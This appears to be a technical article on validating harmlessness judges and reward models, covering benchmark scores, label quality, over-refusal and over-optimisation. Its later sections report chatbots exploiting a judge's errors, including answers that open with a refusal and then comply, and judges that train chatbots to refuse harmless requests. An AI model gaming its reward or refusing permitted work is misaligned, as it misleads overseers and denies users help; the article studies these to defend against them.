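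The drawback of this finer scale is that a language model supplied the labels. In a sample of 200 pairs from *RMB* and the original RewardBench, three annotators agreed with *RMB*'s harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time and with RewardBench's 89.1% of the time. Given the sample size, the first figure is uncertain by at least 6 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to RewardBench's simple choice between refusing and complying. This explanation is probably right, and it also fits Meta's results.

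### Reward models against prompted judges

The table shows the safety scores of some leading models on RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Type | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 96.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 96.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 90.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 90.3% |
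| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 88.1% |

With 450 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.6 points for a score of 97% and about ±2.8 points for a score of 90%. The differences among the top three are therefore too small to be meaningful, but their lead over the prompted judges is real. This lead doesn't show that reward models are better at judging harm. Malik and colleagues note that the providers' own safety filters may have blocked some of the requests, which would lower the prompted judges' scores. The chat models also date from 2025 and have newer successors.

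The choice of training data explains much of the variation. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama chat model on two datasets. The Safety score was 86.7% with a general preference mixture and 92.0% with the public pairs that Skywork's developers collected. Those pairs closely resemble the test because they include many refusals matched with compliant answers.

The same models do much worse when the differences between responses are smaller. The first version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores 94.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2 but ranks only 72.1% of *RMB*'s harmlessness pairs correctly. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 93.3% and 75.9% on the same tests. *RMB* also has a best-of-n test, in which a judge must score the best response above every worse one in a list.

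| Judge | Type | *RMB* pairs | *RMB* best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 72.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 66.1% | 29.9% |

Neither prompted judges nor reward models are clearly better here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Skywork model perform about equally well on pairs, but Claude does much worse in the best-of-n test. This is likely because a prompted judge compares the best response with each alternative separately and can make a mistake in any of these comparisons. A reward model scores the best response once, and a high enough score beats all the alternatives, which helps when choosing among many answers.

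GPT-4o's lead is somewhat suspect because a related model wrote the labels. Those labels match people's judgements 78.0% of the time. A judge that matches 81.4% of the labels could, in principle, agree with people anywhere from 59% to 97% of the time, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labels or different ones. The test can't distinguish these cases, so a developer can learn very little about agreement with people from small differences near the top of this table.

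A high score also doesn't guarantee that a judge is robust. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether reward models remain reliable when inputs change as they do in real use. Nearly all the models it audited were at high risk of failing on the safety parts of both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and RewardBench 2 exposed far more weaknesses.

### Does a good score predict a good chatbot?

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict performance in two of the main uses of reward models. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. None of the tasks measured harmlessness, so the result supports the benchmark's method more than its safety part.

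The results for reinforcement learning were much weaker. The researchers trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models. A reward model that scored 55.6% on the benchmark raised the chatbot's average result from 54.1 to 60.7, while one that scored 72.9% raised it only to 54.5. The lower-scoring reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The higher-scoring one started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup, instead of using the finished model.

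They also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. This supports Touvron and colleagues' suspicion that Meta's judges favoured Meta's chatbot. A developer comparing its chatbot with a competitor's should use a judge built on neither chatbot's underlying model, or at least check the result with human raters.

### Whose judgement counts

The calculations so far treat disagreement as random error around a common opinion. Some disagreement is random, because people get tired or misread a response, and averaging ratings from more people reduces this error.

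*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of whether chatbots support their users' ability to make their own decisions, found that a language model agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual workers did. In the study, 468 online workers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings for each. The researchers measured agreement with α, a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Individual workers had an α of 0.320 with the average of the other workers, while o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had an α of 0.583 with the human average. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggested that the workers lacked knowledge of the subject or time for the task.

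This study isn't about harm. Its researchers also wrote the standard that o3 applied, so it is not surprising that they sided with o3. Still, the study indicates that matching one crowdworker's label is a poor target for developers, and that low accuracy can result from bad labels as easily as from a bad judge.

Averaging is less helpful when people disagree because they have different values or face different risks. Suppose that 75 of 100 raters belong to one group and 25 to another, and that 20% of the first group and 80% of the second find a joke about the second group harmful. Only 35 raters find it harmful overall, so the majority label is "harmless". If a developer draws three raters at random for each response, most panels will reach the same verdict, and a judge trained on these labels will score the joke as harmless. Drawing more raters from the same pool would make this verdict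 more likely. The judge could then agree almost perfectly with the majority labels even though most of the second group would consider its verdict wrong.

The agreement rates above can't show how often this happens, because they pool everyone's answers. A developer can find out by recording each rater's group and comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them. If raters agree much more within groups, the groups judge harm differently, and a single label per response doesn't record that difference. The developer then has to decide whose view should count for which kind of harm, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy. That decision also affects who labels the data. OpenAI tried to hire labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. This is sensible, but a labeller's guess about how another group would react is weaker evidence than the judgement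 of someone in that group.

### A validation checklist

Public benchmarks are useful for rejecting bad judges, but a developer has to run their own test to find out whether a judge agrees with people on the responses it will score.

1. Take prompts from the intended use, plus adversarial ones, and have the current chatbot write the responses. If the judge will compare different chatbots, include responses from each of them. Keep every test prompt out of the training data.
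2. Use only one pair per conversation. Anthropic's conversations contain about four comparisons each, and these resemble each other. If results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, 400 pairs from 100 conversations tell the developer only as much as 250 independent ones.
3. Have annotators label each response as safe or unsafe and record how strong their preference is. Report accuracy separately for safe-against-unsafe pairs, pairs of safe responses and pairs of unsafe responses. With 400 pairs in a group, an accuracy of 57% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points, which is just enough to tell it from guessing. With 100 pairs, it is nearly ±10.
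4. Give about 300 of the pairs, spread over the three groups, to five raters each, and include raters from the groups that the harms concern. Five raters form ten pairs of raters. If they split four to one, six of those ten agree, and if they split three to two, only four do. Averaging these shares gives the agreement rate and therefore the range for the ceiling.
5. Compare the judge with people on equal terms. If the judge matches a single rater's choice more often than a second rater does, it predicts people's choices better than another person would. If the target is a majority vote, compare the judge with one rater's success at predicting the majority of the others.
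6. Read the pairs that the judge ranks wrongly even though all five raters agree. These are the clearest errors, and a handful of them can reveal more than a change of one point in the average.

The developer should repeat the test on fresh responses whenever the chatbot or the judge changes, with the same proportions of the three groups.

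## Over-refusal and optimisation against the judge

A harmlessness judge can agree well with people on held-out pairs, yet training a chatbot on its scores can still produce a bad chatbot. The judge may have learned to score refusals highly whatever the user asks, so the chatbot learns to refuse harmless requests. Training also favours high-scoring responses, including some that the judge overrates.

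### Judges that prefer refusals

Tanwar and Atanasova measured how strongly training on Anthropic's data makes a judge favour refusals. They trained each of six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families separately on harmlessness pairs only, on helpfulness pairs only, and on both, with three random seeds per combination. All 54 resulting reward models were trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

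A harmful XSTest prompt in RewardBench might ask how to shoot a neighbour's dog, while a harmless one might ask how to shoot a running dog at dusk without a flash. The table gives average accuracy on these prompts and on three other sets, which contain requests that a chatbot should refuse.

| Test | Harmlessness pairs only | Helpfulness pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
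| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Do Not Answer | 88.7% | 11.2% | 31.2% |

A judge that always prefers the refusal would score 100% and 0% on the two XSTest rows, and the harmlessness-only judges come close to that. Over all 404 XSTest prompts, they are right about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet the same judges reach an ordinary 70% to 74% on held-out pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Those pairs come from the same crowdworkers trying to provoke bad answers, so they include few cases where refusing is a mistake.

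Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs improves results on harmless prompts, but on dangerous requests the resulting judges score the harmful answer above the refusal more often than not. The proportions probably explain much of this, since helpfulness comparisons make up most of Anthropic's dataset but only a tenth of the mix for Meta's safety judge. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on the full Anthropic dataset is a poor harmlessness judge.

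Tanwar and Atanasova also report "behavioural retention", which is the share of items ranked correctly by at least one of the two specialised judges that the mixed judge also ranked correctly. Retention averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. On the safety tests, the loss is smaller than this suggests. One specialised judge nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours answering, so at least one of them is right on almost every item. Retention is therefore close to the mixed judge's plain accuracy, which was 61% on the harmlessness tasks.

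### Where the conflict sits in the model

To look for a cause, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons in each specialised judge with the highest average activation on that judge's own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness judges shared about half of their selected neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

Setting these shared neurons to zero in the mixed judge lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to neurons that mattered for only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The researchers then copied activations from each specialised judge into the mixed judge's shared neurons. On harmlessness tasks, the two sources tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, both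 scores were close to zero, so the evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

The ablation of the harmlessness-only judges is harder to interpret. Removing their most active neurons lowered accuracy by 27 points on prompts that deserve a refusal and raised it by 27 points on prompts that deserve an answer. Those neurons may carry the preference for refusals. But both accuracies moved towards 50%, which could also happen if the ablation damaged the judges so much that they partly guessed.

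### What small models can show

The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading public judges. For the harmlessness-only judges, size doesn't seem to matter much. The largest ranked 4.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts correctly, and the smallest GPT-2 model ranked 6.7% correctly. A bigger model trained on the same pairs may have the same problem, because little in those pairs would train it to behave differently.

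Mixing the two objectives may reduce accuracy mainly in small models. On held-out Anthropic pairs, the mixed judge was about 6 points less accurate than the specialised judges at 135 million parameters, but only about 1 point less accurate at 1.7 billion. A model with 8 or 70 billion parameters might learn both objectives with almost no loss of accuracy.

None of the 54 models was trained with a margin, and nobody trained a chatbot on their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether a margin strengthens the preference for refusals, or how much of that preference a chatbot would learn.

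### How a margin could strengthen the shortcut

There is reason to expect some margins to increase over-refusal, because the loss rewards a wide gap equally whether it comes from detecting harm or from detecting the words "I'm sorry". If refusals win 90% of the training pairs that set them against answers, adding a margin of 3 to the logistic form of the loss widens the gap it settles at, in favour of refusals, from 2.20 to 5.08.

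A constant margin doesn't necessarily make over-refusal worse, since it widens the score gaps for all other qualities too, and by proportionally more for weaker preferences. A margin based on strength ratings is riskier because annotators will often rate a refusal "significantly better" than a harmful answer, so those pairs get a large margin, while the pairs that teach tone and usefulness are rated closer and get little or none.

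Suppose those smaller qualities give a good answer to the photography question a lead of 3 points over a refusal. Without a margin, the refusal's bonus is 2.20, so the answer still scores 0.80 higher. With the large margin on the refusal pairs, the bonus is 5.08, so the refusal scores 2.08 higher. LEGEND's margins, which may favour refusals, could have a similar effect.

This is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result. A real judge scores the response together with the prompt rather than simply adding up bonuses, so it can learn that refusals are good only when the request is harmful, provided the data contain enough harmless requests. There is also some evidence against the worry. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a rating-based margin raised the Safety score on RewardBench, even though a third of the safety cases there reward answering. However, that model was trained on general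 preference data, where refusals win much less often than in harmlessness data. Anyone who adds a margin to harmlessness data should compare accuracy on harmless prompts with and without it.

### Remedies for over-refusal

The most direct remedy is to add pairs in which the prompt is harmless, the chosen response is a useful answer and the rejected response is a refusal. If a refusal is the chosen response in 90% of the existing pairs, adding an equal number of these new pairs lowers that share to 45%. A response then no longer scores higher just for being a refusal, so the judge can only separate the pairs by using the prompt.

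The harmless prompts should sound as alarming as the harmful ones. If all the new pairs are about recipes and holidays, the judge can learn to favour refusals whenever a prompt contains the word "shoot". It helps to write the prompts in twos, with nearly the same wording but different intent, like the two questions about shooting a dog.

Another option is to use a separate helpfulness judge, as Meta and the PKU team did. The harmlessness judge can then stay strict, because the chatbot loses helpfulness reward when it refuses a reasonable request. This works only if the rule for combining the two scores gives helpfulness enough weight on harmless prompts.

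Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the test set needs borderline prompts, with separate results for prompts the model should answer and prompts it should refuse. A combined figure can look acceptable even when the judge is nearly perfect on one group and nearly always wrong on the other. The test prompts should also come from a different source than the new training pairs. Otherwise, the judge may have learned only one writer's idea of a borderline request, and the test would not reveal it.

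### Over-optimisation

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to the barking dog question and the judge picks the one it scores highest. That answer may be the least harmful, or it may be one that the judge overrates. An overrated answer is much more likely to appear among 16,000 answers than among 16. Over-optimisation means selecting or training on a judge's scores so heavily that the true quality of the responses falls while the scores keep rising.

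*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the classic measurements of optimisation against a reward model. Because human labels would have been too expensive, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons. They then used a smaller model to select responses or train a policy, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

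For best-of-n sampling, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original chatbot's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors catch up. The gain is greatest at d = α / 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

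| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, going from 16 answers to 148 takes nine times the computation for a small gain, and everything beyond that makes the chosen answer worse. (The formula has decent support. Gao and colleagues settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it in an experiment up to 60,000.)

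Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and then a fall, with log d in place of the second d in the formula. It moved the chatbot much further from the original for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

Ordinary noise accounts for part of the effect. If true quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed and vary equally among the candidates, only half of any increase in the score reflects better quality. But such noise would slow the improvement, not reverse it. The fall in quality suggests that errors become larger in unusual responses, or that some feature raises the score without improving the response. The harmless but irrelevant answers that LEGEND's judges picked in best-of-n sampling are a plausible example.

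Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold score. A penalty on KL divergence, which Meta also used, worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers suspect this result depends on their settings.

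### How far the data allow one to go

How hard can a developer optimise with a given number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a simple rule. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If K is well below log M, the chatbot could still gain from more optimisation. If K is well above it, the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide further changes, and the chatbot risks exploiting errors.

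The researchers derived the rule from a simplified model in which optimisation means choosing among random draws using noisy comparisons. They then tested it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Because of the logarithm, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are about 32 times as many as Anthropic's 43,966 on harmlessness, but log M is only 14.2 instead of 10.7. If the amount of data is the limiting factor, the achievable gain rises by about 15%. The full version of the rule multiplies M by a factor that reflects how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. Nobody knows this factor for harmlessness data, so the rule shows how the safe amount of optimisation grows with more data, but not how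 large that amount is. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used general prompts and a model in place of people.

### An accurate judge can be a slow teacher

Apart from the risk of over-optimisation, a judge can make it hard for the chatbot to improve at all. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the judge's scores differ little across the responses the chatbot is likely to write to a prompt.

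Reinforcement learning favours answers that score above the chatbot's average, so training barely changes the chatbot if its likely answers all score almost the same, even when the judge ranks them perfectly. The time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

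The researchers tested the idea on a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. The judges differed in how many of their training prompts used pairs of the chatbot's own answers; the other prompts used pairs from a public dataset. They also built a judge that ranked answers perfectly but compressed their scores.

| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
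|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The chatbot improved much more slowly with the perfect judge than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of judges, and the artificial one strongly influences them, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold generally. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges and could start to fall.

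None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, where a perfect ranking is always best. The right judge also depends on the chatbot, since the same judge can give well-spread scores to one chatbot's answers and almost identical scores to another's.

### Errors that help training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some wrong scores speed up learning. In its simplified setting, training pushes an answer up or down by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A mediocre answer that the chatbot writes often can therefore crowd out an excellent one that it rarely writes.

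Suppose a chatbot responds to a message about self-harm with a bare refusal 20% of the time, a careful and supportive answer 1% of the time, and something bad otherwise. The true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, so the average is −0.62. Training pushes each response up in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This push is 0.20 · 1.42 = 0.28 for the refusal and 0.01 · 1.62 = 0.016 for the careful answer. Training therefore makes the chatbot refuse, and it can keep refusing for a very long time. If a judge mistakenly gives the refusal −1 as well, the refusal no longer gains, and training favours the careful answer from the start.

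A judge that overrates refusals can teach a chatbot to refuse harmless requests. Refusals are easy for most chatbots to produce, so even a small scoring error in favour of refusals could make this a serious problem.

The researchers used this theory to adjust pairwise accuracy. They call the result "harm-aware" accuracy, where "harm" means harm to the training process, not harmful content. It does not penalise a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the chatbot's average, because training then won't encourage that response. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it cannot replace a trial run. It would also be a poor measure for a judge that filters responses, where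 ranking an unsafe answer above a safe one is a mistake regardless of the average score.

### What a margin does to the spread

A margin widens score gaps, and *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) argues that it can therefore be used to increase reward variance. If a chatbot gives only two responses, each half the time, the variance of their scores is Δ²/4, where Δ is the gap between the two scores. For a pair with an 80% majority, a margin of 3 raises the gap from 1.39 to 4.10 and the variance from 0.48 to 4.20.

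Most of that increase is only a change of scale, though. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, but normalising the scores before training cancels this change. Developers usually do this, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. A margin therefore helps only if it spreads out the scores of the chatbot's likely answers more than those of other answers.

Margins split the scores of Meta's helpfulness judge into two clusters. Suppose a harmlessness judge has one cluster around 3 and another around −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a chatbot's answers fall equally in both, the scores have a variance of 1 after normalising. Once the chatbot improves and all its answers fall in the upper cluster, the variance on the same scale is about 0.01. The chatbot would then learn very slowly, even though a bare refusal and a careful answer may still differ greatly. DeepSeek's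 training method would instead magnify the small differences in score, along with any noise in them. No one has tested this on a margin-trained harmlessness judge, but it is another reason to prefer small margins for reinforcement learning.

Ru and colleagues found that wider gaps can help. On Anthropic's data and similar preference data, their method raised chatbots' win rates by an average of 5.2%, or 3.4% after correcting for length. But the method also filters noisy pairs and rearranges the training batches. It changes the implied scores of a chatbot trained with a DPO-style loss, so the result is only weak evidence about a separate reward model, and win rates don't measure harmlessness.

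### Safety judges as training rewards

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test of what happens to a safety judge's errors during training. Its main judge, a commercial product called Jev, answers a fixed question about whether a response is harmful and returns a probability. Jev was not a margin-trained reward model, so the results are not direct evidence about margins, but any judge with blind spots faces the same danger.

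Before training, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. The judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A chatbot trained on the judge's scores could in principle learn to produce more of the harm the judge misses.

The researchers then trained two chatbots, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, rewarding them when the judge gave their responses to harmful prompts a low probability of harm. A second model, Qwen3Guard, was the main reference for which responses were actually harmful. The researchers tracked how many harmful responses the judge confidently passed, and what share these made up of all remaining harmful responses. The following figures come from one of the main runs and are given per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts.

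| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 |
| Confidently passed by the judge | 148 | 54 |
| Share of harm passed | 14% | 18% |

Training usually reduced both the harm that the judge detected and the harm it missed, but the detected harm fell faster. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used the judge's probability as the reward, significantly in seven of them. Missed harm rose as a share of the remaining harm in 37 of 44 comparisons (11 runs under four definitions of harm). A developer who looked only at this share would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had learned to exploit the judge.

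Using a reward of 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful" instead of the probability raised passed harm from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. In 92% of the groups of eight answers to a harmful prompt, all eight got the same reward, so those groups contributed nothing to training. A margin-trained judge could cause the same problem. If a large margin pushes its scores to 5 and −5, a sigmoid turns them into 0.993 and 0.007, which is nearly a 0/1 reward.

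WildGuard, an open safety classifier, did worse than the commercial judge in one respect. When WildGuard supplied the reward, passed harm did not increase as measured by the main reference, but as measured by a second reference model, gpt-oss, it rose significantly in one of two runs, from 1.0% to 2.0%. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A reward model that has learned to score refusals highly would probably be vulnerable to the same kind of response.

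Two annotators who read 200 late responses from two other runs also disagreed with the reference models. Of the responses that the judge passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13% were harmful according to the final human label. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so many of these responses were probably borderline. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models overestimate how much harm the judge passed, which makes the trends more informative than the exact percentages.

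### What to monitor

The most valuable check is a fresh set of human labels on the chatbot's outputs from late in training. Random sampling is inefficient because missed harm is rare. At a rate of 54 missed cases in 10,000 responses, labelling a thousand would find about five. A better approach is to label many of the responses on which two judges disagree, plus a random sample of those that both pass, and then weight the results by how common each group is. The sample of passed responses can't be too small, because even if 300 of them contain no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

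A second judge reduces the work this takes, but its agreement with the first is only weak evidence that a response is harmless. Of the 30 harmful responses that the commercial judge passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. More capable models don't necessarily solve this. In the human audit, two frontier models caught only one of the ten harmful responses that the judge had confidently passed. A second judge is therefore most useful for deciding what people should read, and it should be trained on different data from the first if possible.

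Developers should measure refusal rates separately on harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the reward penalised refusals on benign prompts, yet one of the two chatbots went from refusing 18% of a hard set of borderline prompts to refusing 48% in one run and 77% in the other. On the easier XSTest prompts, its refusal rate rose from 8% to 10% and 21%, so an easy test would have missed much of the problem. The other chatbot refused slightly less often after training, so the judge alone doesn't explain the result. The person or program counting refusals has to read the whole response, or an answer that apologises and then complies will count as a refusal.

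Usefulness needs its own measure, because both chatbots lost most comparisons with their original versions when trained for safety alone. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts raised the first chatbot's win rates from 23% and 34% to 59% and 53%, and attacks on it also succeeded less often. The second chatbot improved but still lost slightly more often than it won.

The distribution of scores can warn of problems before any labels arrive. If the average score keeps rising while human ratings stay flat, the chatbot is probably exploiting the judge's errors. If answers to the same prompt get similar scores, the chatbot has little left to learn from the judge. These checks should be made at several points in the run. In one experiment that used a language model's 0/1 verdicts, attacks succeeded 73% of the time at step 100, 2% at step 200 and 8% at step 300.

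When the checks reveal a consistent error, the developer should collect new comparisons from the current chatbot, add them to the old ones, and retrain the judge on both. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the judge trained only on the chatbot's own answers was the most accurate on those answers, but on others it was 13 points less accurate than the judge trained on none of the chatbot's answers. Keeping a quarter of the prompts from the public dataset recovered most of that loss and lowered accuracy on the chatbot's own answers by less than half a point.
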